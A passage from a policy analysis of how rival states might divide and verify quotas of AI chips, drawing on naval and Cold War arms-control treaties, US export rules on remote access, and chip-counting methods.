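Chips fail, or become too expensive to run compared with newer ones, and this changes the results a good deal. Suppose chips last five years and each state starts with equal numbers of each age. A then loses 2 million chips a year and B loses 200,000. If each may add 1 million a year, A has 9 million after one year and B has 1.8 million. After three years they have 7 million and 3.4 million, and after five years each has 5 million.

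The starting stocks don't affect the result because, as under a cap on factory output, a stock settles at the yearly additions multiplied by a chip's lifetime. A negotiator who accepts equal yearly additions therefore accepts equal stocks within one chip lifetime, whatever the agreement says about present holdings. To stay at 10 million, A would need to add 2 million chips a year. If the agreement froze stocks at 10 million and 1 million but also limited each side to 1 million new chips a year, A would fall to 5 million and never reach its stock limit again, while B stayed at 1 million.

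The two sides would probably argue about how long chips last. If chips last eight years, equal additions of 1 million a year bring both states to 8 million chips after eight years.

A division of chips between rivals would need a replacement rule from the first year, whereas a division of warships could last for more than a decade. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed not to replace a new cruiser until it was 20 years old, a new destroyer until it was 16, or a submarine until it was 13.

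### How large the real gap is

Estimates of the American lead in computing vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the ratio of American to Chinese computing at between 9:1 and 12:1 in April 2026. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about 3:1.

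The CSIS ratio is lower mainly because CSIS counts chips without adjusting for their performance. Of the 4.6 million Chinese chips, 1.9 million are H20s and B20s, models that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. An H20 does about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, so 1.9 million of them would equal fewer than 300,000 H100s. CSIS acknowledges that the true gap in computing is larger than its count suggests. But the count also leaves out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap.

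Production figures are also in dispute. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. An H200 has about a third more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the 910C. If the roughly 600,000 disputed chips were all 910Cs, they would amount to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of State B's AI hardware. Adding them to State B's total would change a 10:1 ratio to about 7:1.

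*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, projects the gap to 2030. It compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. (Deciding whose quota a rented chip should count against is a separate problem.) Rhodium modelled two scenarios, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

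| American policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: China may rent through big American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: no remote access, smuggling or H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Both rows include a fivefold gap, which could result from lenient US policy and a struggling Chinese industry, or from strict US policy and a thriving Chinese industry. Rhodium expects US policy to fall between the two. Beijing and Washington could therefore start from the same stocks today but expect very different ratios in four years, which makes it harder to agree on a fair share.

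CSIS thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. In 2025 it judged that China had enough chips to equal the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 each, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. In the two-state example, if A's largest laboratory used a tenth of A's chips and B gave 80 per cent of its own to a single project, A's laboratory would have 1 million chips and B's project would have 800,000.

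This has some merit, since Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing. But Epoch also expects their share to grow, perhaps a great deal within a few years. In a forecast for 2027, the AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool almost all its computing and the United States hardly any, and still found the United States ahead. CSIS itself thinks that pooling will stop working once a single model needs millions of chips, which it expects by about 2030. Pooling also helps mainly with training, not with military uses that depend on running many copies of a finished model.

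A state worried about training would therefore care more about its rival's largest cluster than about the exact ratio, and might trade a larger quota for a limit on cluster size.

### A ratio in American export rules

The United States has already tried to manage China's chips by ratio, although without an agreement. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers bought. AI Frontiers calculated that this could permit as many as 2 million sales. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 2 million of them would triple State B's holdings.

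This rule limits the flow of chips, so the ratio of the two countries' stocks moves toward the ratio of their purchases. Suppose A starts with 10 million chips and B with 1 million. A buys 2 million a year, just enough to replace the ones it loses, and B buys 1 million. After five years A still has 10 million and B has 5 million, plus any it makes at home. Without counting those, the ratio has moved from 10:1 to 2:1. In reality the change would be smaller, because American companies also buy newer chips that the rule does not count and Chinese companies cannot have.

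AI Frontiers says that half is too generous and suggests aiming for an overall American advantage of 8:1 or 9:1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a floor of 10:1 for total data-centre computing, and sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below it. Under that rule, B could add 100,000 chips for every million that A added. The intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies are not set up for commercial intelligence, and that one bad estimate would determine a full year of sales, while the chips sold would stay in use for several more years.

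China has not welcomed its permitted share. FDD cited reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude those chips from subsidy programmes.

### The ratio of 1922

The most famous attempt to divide an arsenal by ratio is the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning many capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals thought would decide a war at sea. On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships each navy should scrap and the ratio their fleets should keep afterwards.

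The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each, a third of the American figure. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. Together, the three largest navies gave up 70 ships that they had built, begun or planned.

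These tonnages were the eventual sizes of the fleets. At first Britain kept 22 ships totaling 580,450 tons, the United States 18 ships totaling 500,650 tons, and Japan 10 ships totaling 301,320 tons. The treaty combined a fixed ratio with convergence, since the navies would reach 5:5:3 as they replaced old ships.

Japan's admirals had wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one. Both navies' war plans assumed the Americans would cross the Pacific for a great battle, and Japanese strategists doubted they could win it with 60 per cent. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, responded by asking for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands. Article XIX granted it for most of the islands that the three powers held there, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.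 An American fleet without forward bases would arrive in Asian waters in need of supplies and repairs, so 60 per cent now gave Japan about the security it wanted. Japan also kept its prized new battleship, the *Mutsu*. American codebreakers read Tokyo's cables throughout the negotiations, which confirmed how little the Japanese government would accept.

France had asked for twice as much tonnage and disliked being given the same limit as Italy. It gave way under American and British pressure, after receiving concessions on cruisers and submarines.

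Those concessions left the number of cruisers unlimited. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the navies were soon competing to build cruisers of just that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to smaller ships and failed. The British insisted on more cruisers than anyone else, the Japanese wanted a better ratio than 60 per cent, and an American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

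The powers succeeded in London in 1930 with a compromise that let the American and Japanese governments each show their own navy a favourable ratio. Japan would have almost 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships that both navies cared about most. Because the Americans would not finish the last of their heavy cruisers until 1938, Japan would still have 72 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, shortly before the treaty was due to expire.

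It did not satisfy the Japanese navy. Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff and an opponent of the 1922 treaty, insisted on a full 70 per cent for honour as well as safety. Prime Minister Hamaguchi replied that refusing would start an arms race Japan could not win, and he needed the emperor's help to get the new treaty through. Six weeks after he won the final vote, a gunman shot him, and he died some months later. Over the next few years, Kato's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

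At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. When the powers met in London again a year later, the Japanese delegates demanded a "common upper limit", meaning parity with America and Britain. They did not get it and walked out on 15 January 1936. The United States, France and Britain signed a new treaty without them (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), but its limits were of little use in the Pacific because they did not bind Japan.

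In strategic terms, Japan had done well. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen Detroit's factories and believed that the ratio restrained the Americans more than it did Japan. Without a treaty, they could have outbuilt Japan by much more than five to three. But by the 1930s, according to the Naval Institute's history, the powers had come to treat their navies as measures of status, and a permanent limit of 60 per cent looked like an insult.

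### How far the naval example applies to chips

The fortification clause is probably the most useful part of the story. Japan accepted a smaller share because the Americans and British gave it something else that addressed the same fear. A state with few chips could also ask for compensation outside the ratio. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. The resulting agreement restricts mostly the Americans, and China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of the economic gains. Some Chinese officials might value that more than another million chips, though it would leave China dependent on American goodwill.

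The parties to a chip treaty would be likely to compete in whatever it left unlimited, as the naval powers did with cruisers. If the treaty limited large data-centre chips, companies might turn to gaming processors, or to memory-heavy chips that a ceiling on speed undercounts. Governments could also spend the money they saved on better algorithms. The naval powers took eight years to limit cruisers, longer than many chips last.

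Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Battleships did nothing for the civilian economy, so finance ministers were glad to scrap some. AI chips earn money, and Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Governments also owned their navies, whereas five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Their shareholders would want compensation for anything a treaty made them scrap. Finally, the American fleet was less than twice the size of the Japanese one, so the 5:3 ratio roughly matched the existing balance. On most estimates the gap between American and Chinese computing is several times wider, and no ratio that China would consider respectable would come close to matching it.

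### The equal limits of the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly chose equal limits. Their 1972 interim agreement froze missile launchers at about existing numbers, which left the Soviets with more. The US Senate then insisted that later treaties should not leave the United States with less. The 1979 SALT II treaty allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, and the 1991 START treaty allowed each side 1,600, with 6,000 warheads.

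Equal limits required fairly little change because the two arsenals were already similar in size. Both sides could also tolerate them because a country that can destroy its enemy after absorbing a first strike gains little from another thousand warheads. CSIS thinks something similar is true of AI, and that China needs a critical mass of chips, not parity. But nobody has identified a number of chips beyond which more are useless, and companies are not behaving as if one existed.

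An equal limit for States A and B means that one destroys most of its chips, the other catches up, or both. Chinese officials may also not find the precedent of American and Soviet nuclear coordination attractive. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its writer mentioned this precedent to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

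### Bargaining over future power

Shares of the ceiling are hard to bargain over because they affect each state's bargaining power later. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state may refuse to give up strategically valuable territory even on good terms, because the rival who gets it will be stronger and can then demand more. The rival may promise not to, but nobody can enforce that promise. Chips raise the same problem because a state that gets more of them can do more AI research, build better weapons and negotiate from a stronger position in the next round of talks.

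Some invented numbers show how much room this leaves. Suppose each state expects to receive a share of AI's benefits equal to its share of the two states' computing. Suppose too that an unrestrained race carries a 30 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves nobody with anything, and that an agreement would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. A state then gains from an agreement if

(1 − risk with a deal) × share with a deal > (1 − risk without one) × share without one

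State A has 91 per cent of the computing, so racing is worth 0.7 × 91, or 64 per cent of the possible benefits, to it. It should accept any share above 64 ÷ 0.95, or 67 per cent. State B has 9 per cent of the computing, and by the same calculation it should accept any share above 7 per cent. Any ratio between about 2:1 and 14:1 would leave both better off than racing. The 5:3 split falls just outside this range because it gives A only 62.5 per cent.

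Fearon's problem narrows that range. At 3:1, A has 75 per cent, which is better for A than racing if the split lasts. But if A expects B to use its larger stock to catch up and then insist on parity, A must value the agreement at only a 50 per cent share, and it will refuse. Small yearly steps could help because A could stop after any step if B began to press for more, although A would not recover what it had already conceded.

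The two governments' forecasts also matter. If A expects to lead by 17:1 without an agreement and B expects A to lead by only 3:1, the two extremes of Rhodium's range for 2030, then A needs at least 70 per cent and B at least 18 per cent, so they can still make a deal. But if both also believe that racing carries a risk of only 10 per cent, A needs 89 per cent and B 24 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent. A government that thinks the race is fairly safe and expects to win it will not find any division acceptable. Many people in Washington, and possibly in Beijing, seem to hold both views.

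### Whether Washington should threaten to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and should use the threat to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, had proposed that the two governments jointly back a single laboratory, so that they would not have to divide anything.

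In the arithmetic above, the threat lowers what China can expect without an agreement. Rhodium's figures give a rough idea of how much. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, moving from the transactional policy to the strict one widens the 2030 gap from 5 times to 17 times and cuts China's share of the two countries' computing from 17 per cent to 6 per cent. If production grows quickly, the gap widens only from 3 times to 5 times, and the share falls from 25 per cent to 17 per cent. The threat is therefore stronger if Chinese production grows slowly.

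The main objection is therefore that pressure speeds up Chinese self-reliance and so destroys the leverage it depends on. Rhodium attributes this view to Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and to other technology figures who would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Dependence also makes a customer easier to threaten. If State B bought all its chips from State A and they lasted five years, B would lose half its computing within two and a half years of an embargo, and no one would need to inspect anything.

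China's behaviour suggests that selling it chips would not make it very dependent on them. In the autumn of 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China's internet regulator once again told companies not to buy from Nvidia. The government also restrained purchases after Trump offered the H200. It is evidently pursuing self-reliance whether Washington is strict or generous, so the objection probably exaggerates the effect of American pressure. But this also weakens Goldstein and Salib's proposal, because a threat to withhold chips has less force against a government that is already refusing some. Rented computing is a better target, since Chinese developers have used it heavily. Epoch's low estimate for Huawei suggests that China will remain short of chips for some years, so the threat to withhold them may keep most of its force for at least that long.

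Beijing would also have to believe the threat. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recounts how the two countries escalated their trade restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated them back down. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was declining to impose new export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. The November 2026 rule on rented computing showed that Washington could still act, but Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to strict enforcement. A half-enforced threat may be the worst choice for anyone who wants an agreement, because it gives Beijing another reason to build its own chips without making the lack of a deal very painful.

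## Deciding whose quota a chip counts against

An AI chip may be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. If a treaty limits how many chips each country may have, it also needs an attribution rule that assigns every chip to a country's quota. Without one, a country could keep to its limit at home and rent as much computing power as it liked abroad.

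### One data centre under four rules

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 200,000 H100-equivalents. The chips are American, a Malaysian company owns them, and a Chinese developer rents all of them over the internet. Suppose also that, not counting this data centre, the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, the same as States A and B. The table gives the US and Chinese totals in millions.

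| Rule | Quota the site counts against | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: where the chips stand | Malaysia's | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |
| Owner: whose company holds them | Malaysia's | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |
| User: whose company rents them | China's | 10 | 1.2 | 8.3:1 |
| Off switch: who can stop them | America's, if Washington has a remote lock | 10.2 | 1 | 10.2:1 |

If Chinese developers rented ten such sites, the ratio would be 3.3:1 under the user rule and 12:1 under the off-switch rule, with the same hardware. Analysts also mix the rules. Rhodium Group's forecasts count American computing by territory and Chinese computing by user, so a chip in Texas rented by a Chinese company could be counted on both sides.

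Counting chips by the territory they are in is the easiest rule to check, because the government that controls the territory can let inspectors in. *Advanced Compute Resources*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes a similar US rule. Issued in January 2025, it gave countries allocations of total processing performance, but BIS never enforced it and has since rescinded it. Both rivals could get around a territorial quota, because China can rent chips abroad and American companies can build data centers there.

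An owner rule depends on company registers and on finding the "ultimate parent", the company at the top of a chain of subsidiaries. American export controls already use this test. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that since November 2023 they have required licences for advanced chips going to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever the subsidiary is. But ownership can be hard to trace, and the owner may not be the one using the chips. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to China's Inspur Group. The US government had blacklisted Inspur but not Aivres, which exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The newspaper found that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba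 ended up using servers from these shipments. If a Southeast Asian company bought such servers, an owner rule would count them against that company's country, even if Chinese companies used them.

A user rule counts chips against the state that benefits from them, but it requires lists of customers. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an American rule of January 2026 requires exporters to give BIS the names of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China or seven other places. Customers can change by the hour, though, and may rent through a reseller. The parties would also have to choose whether to count average or peak use. A developer that rents 200,000 chips for 90 days uses an average of about 50,000 over the year, yet in those 90 days it can do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training. The rule should probably cover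 only customers who decide what the chips run, because otherwise a Chinese student's questions to an American chatbot would count against China's quota.

The off-switch rule is hard to apply when more than one party can switch the chips off. In the Malaysian case, the government could cut the electricity, the owner could close the developer's account, and Washington could lock the chips if they had been built to allow it. The Chinese developer could not prevent any of these. Also, if Nvidia sold China a million lockable chips, the rule would count them against the American quota, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

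The choice between these rules depends on which danger the parties fear. The user matters most for training, because a renter can train a model and copy it home before anyone cuts the connection. Control matters more for a long cyber campaign that needs many copies of a model running at once, because a hostile host could shut it down within hours. Territory is a reasonable proxy for control, since a government can seize buildings on its own soil. A workable treaty might therefore count chips inside member states by territory and large rentals in other countries by user. The Malaysian site would then count against China's quota if Malaysia had not joined. A Chinese developer could still train a model on rented chips in Virginia, so the parties would need a separate limit on training runs.

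### The American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The US government had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will supply "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

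Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, enough to do 10^24 FLOP of training in 38 days. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that an operator has linked to share work. The rule still applies after the chips' sale. If an operator bought chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later turned them over to a Chinese developer, the change could require a licence. Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

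BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same chips could be switched to training a language model the same day, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on checking what they run.

The second part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to people or uses that the exporter's government has not authorised. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this part if the seller reports the shipments. BIS also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten chip licensing for them.

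The American rule combines three of the four methods. It looks at who uses the chips, classifies those users by their owners, and adds a list of territories. This may suit a licensing office, but it does not produce the total that a treaty needs. Outside the five listed countries, a hundred unlinked sites with 700 H100s each could supply Chinese companies with 70,000 chips while every site stayed below the threshold.

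### Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone selling them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. It does not say that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

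Rhodium says Megaspeed is under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. It also cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry and let the listing stall for months.

The case shows how difficult an attribution rule would be for inspectors to apply. Before 19 November, a company in Southeast Asia faced very different legal treatment depending on whether it rented computing to Chinese customers, was itself the subsidiary of a Chinese company, or shipped the chips to China. Even the status of past rentals is disputed, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current statements about them contestable. An export office can blacklist a company because of a risk, but inspectors enforcing a quota would have to count each chip against one state. They could count disputed chips against the state suspected of using them until the owner opened its records,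 but Beijing would object, with some justification, that this presumes guilt.

### Ceilings for alliances

Many of these disputes would disappear if the parties counted chips by alliance. A chip in Germany that is owned by a Dutch company and used by a Canadian customer would count against the Western bloc under any of the four rules, unless a chipmaker outside the bloc can switch it off.

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (British foreign ministry, FCDO, 1993), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, is a precedent. It limited the armies facing each other in Europe by setting equal ceilings for NATO, which had 16 members, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, which had six. It also set a lower maximum for any one state.

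| Equipment | Each bloc | Any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The treaty covered the land from the Atlantic to the Urals and counted each tank there against the state whose forces held it. An American tank in Germany counted against the American limit, but one in Kansas did not. The Soviet Union moved a great deal of equipment east of the Urals before it signed.

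The maximum for one state was meant to keep any country from holding more than about a third of all the equipment in the area, or about two thirds of its own bloc's. Otherwise, each bloc divided its total among its members as it liked. Every state told all the others its national maximum and gave 90 days' notice of any change. If an increase would have taken the bloc over its ceiling, an ally had to accept a matching cut. The treaty also set smaller limits for zones within the area, so that neither side could mass its forces for a surprise attack. In the innermost zone, each bloc could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units.

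Equal ceilings require larger cuts from the side that starts with more. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* says that the Soviet Union had to make steep cuts while NATO's forces changed little, and that Moscow would never have agreed if the Cold War had not been almost over. Under equal ceilings on chips, the United States would be the side that had to make cuts.

Whether an American quota should include allied and Gulf data centres matters a lot, because some of the planned sites are very large. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At one kilowatt per H100, five gigawatts would run 5 million H100-equivalents, half of the American total in the example, and newer chips would do more computation with the same power.

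Beijing would surely insist on counting chips that American companies install abroad against the American quota, since the companies could otherwise escape any ceiling by building there. But every chip in Abu Dhabi would then mean one fewer in Texas. That would make it harder for Washington to follow Egan's proposal, which is to keep the most advanced training at home and among its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing widely to win over "swing states". Egan also reports that even close allies are calling for computing that does not come from America, and they would be unlikely to welcome a ceiling that Washington divided for them.

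The maximum for any one state would work less well for chips than it did for tanks. If the Western bloc had a ceiling of 12 million chips and no state could hold more than two thirds of it, a United States with 10 million chips would have to scrap 2 million or move them to allied countries, where American companies could still use them. China has no ally with many chips, so the same maximum could leave a third of its bloc's quota unused.

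China claims Taiwan, and if negotiators took that claim literally, a territory rule would count Taiwan's chips against China's quota. The 1990 treaty offers a precedent for counting what is in a disputed territory without recognising the claim to it. It counted Soviet forces in the Baltic states, and the American government explained in FAS's *Letter of Transmittal* that this did not change its refusal to recognise the Soviet annexation.

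### When an ally changes sides

The 1990 treaty defined its blocs by the alliance treaties their members had signed decades earlier. By the time it entered into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. The Soviet successor states had divided the Soviet limits among themselves in an agreement signed in Tashkent in May 1992, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023). The blocs were harder to fix, and the treaty still counted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in the Eastern group when they joined NATO in 1999. Governments signed an adapted version with national limits that year, but it never entered into force, and Russia left the original treaty in 2023.

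Chips could shift the balance faster. Suppose the Western bloc has 12 million chips and China has 1 million, and a Gulf state with 1 million of the bloc's chips changes sides. The ratio falls from 12:1 to 5.5:1, although the state had only a twelfth of the bloc's chips. If the state's share of the quota stays with the West, Western companies can buy a million replacements and the world's total rises. If the share moves with the state, China can increase its quota by winning over allies. And if the treaty keeps the original list of members, as the 1990 treaty did, the state's chips still count against the West's quota even though China's side now has them.

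Giving swing states their own quotas from the start would avoid this bookkeeping, but the balance would still shift if one of them changed sides. The shift would be less lasting than with tanks, which can serve for decades, because a Gulf state that fell out with Washington would have trouble replacing its American chips as they aged.

### Dividing a quota at home

A government also has to divide its quota among its armed forces, companies and universities. It could let current owners keep the chips they have, or auction permits, and Beijing could divide its quota by decree. With a quota of 10 million chips, Washington might reserve 500,000 for the armed forces and 200,000 for universities, and auction permits for the other 9.3 million. The permits would go to the bidders who could earn the most from the chips, and the largest companies would probably win nearly all of them.

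Rivals would care about the division because it affects what a state can do at short notice. If China gave half of its 1 million chips to the armed forces, the Chinese and American militaries would have 500,000 each, even though the United States would have ten times as many chips overall. American generals would point to the equal military totals, while Chinese generals would point to the gap between the national totals.

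A limit on military chips alone would not settle whose quota a chip counts against, since a defence ministry can rent chips from a private company. The negotiators of the 1990 treaty faced a similar problem with tanks. An official American analysis, FAS's *Article III*, explains that the treaty's counting rule covered more than the equipment in what a state chose to call its conventional armed forces. The rule made an exception for police-type security forces, but their infantry fighting vehicles beyond the first 1,000 still counted. The Soviet Union nevertheless assigned army units to coastal defence and the naval infantry and argued that their tanks were exempt. The other parties' objections made it back down in June 1991.

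The treaty also exempted equipment used only for research and development. This was harmless for tanks, because armies need few of them for research. A similar exemption for AI chips would make the limit ineffective, since a leading AI company could describe most of its work as research.

A rival would therefore want every chip to count, whoever holds it, and to see how the total is divided. It might ask for 90 days' notice of large transfers to the armed forces, but that would be hard to enforce because a transfer may require only a new password. It might also ask that no single organisation hold more than, say, a tenth of its country's quota. That would allow an American company 1 million chips and a Chinese one only 100,000. China would probably refuse, because it could no longer pool its chips in one project.

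## Counting existing chips and tracking new ones

Once rivals have agreed on quotas, each must check that the others keep to theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into three jobs: bringing new chips under control as they leave the factory, preventing uses of controlled chips that break the rules, and finding chips that a state has hidden. Doing the first job well makes hidden chips easier to deal with, because if every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began, and those lose value every year.

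Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations states make when they join. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hard part of an agreement between rivals. Even if a Chinese ministry knew where every chip in the country was, the United States would need evidence that the ministry's reports were accurate.

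### The opening count

A count would start with each government listing its data centres and the number of chips of each model in them. The model matters because chips differ a good deal in computing power. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, and that they had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

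The other side would then compare the list with sales records. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from public information. For Nvidia's chips, it starts from the company's statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming companies, and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, about as many as State B owns in the two-state example.

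The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

That total is for the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch has also begun to map where chips are delivered. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The Chinese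 figure is about double the share that Epoch had attributed to Chinese owners, but that share measures ownership, not where chips are delivered.

Sales records also don't show where chips go after the first delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chipmaker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may only assemble servers, and the chips may not start work until weeks or months later. If Broadcom delivers 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter and the delay is two months, about 1.3 million of them are delivered but not yet in use at any moment. A declaration would therefore have to cover warehouses and assembly plants as well as working data centres. Epoch's ownership figures also omit unsold stock and smuggled chips, and they do not show where a company keeps its chips.

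Customs records can fill some of the gaps, because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares these records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $34,000 per chip, the average price one large buyer in the region paid, the difference would come to roughly 95,000 chips. Customs data can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

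### A register of serial numbers

The parties need a register that lists each chip's serial number, model, owner and site, because totals can agree on paper even when chips are not where their owners say they are. Owners have to report any chip they move.

The United States and Russia ran a register of this kind for nuclear weapons under New START. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent string of letters and numbers. When either country moved one between bases or sent one to be scrapped, it sent the other country a notice, usually within five days. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices.

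Inspectors checked the register against the weapons themselves. Each year, they could make up to ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to places that held only undeployed ones. After landing, the team named the site it would inspect, and within an hour the host had to stop moving weapons there. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Technicians opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

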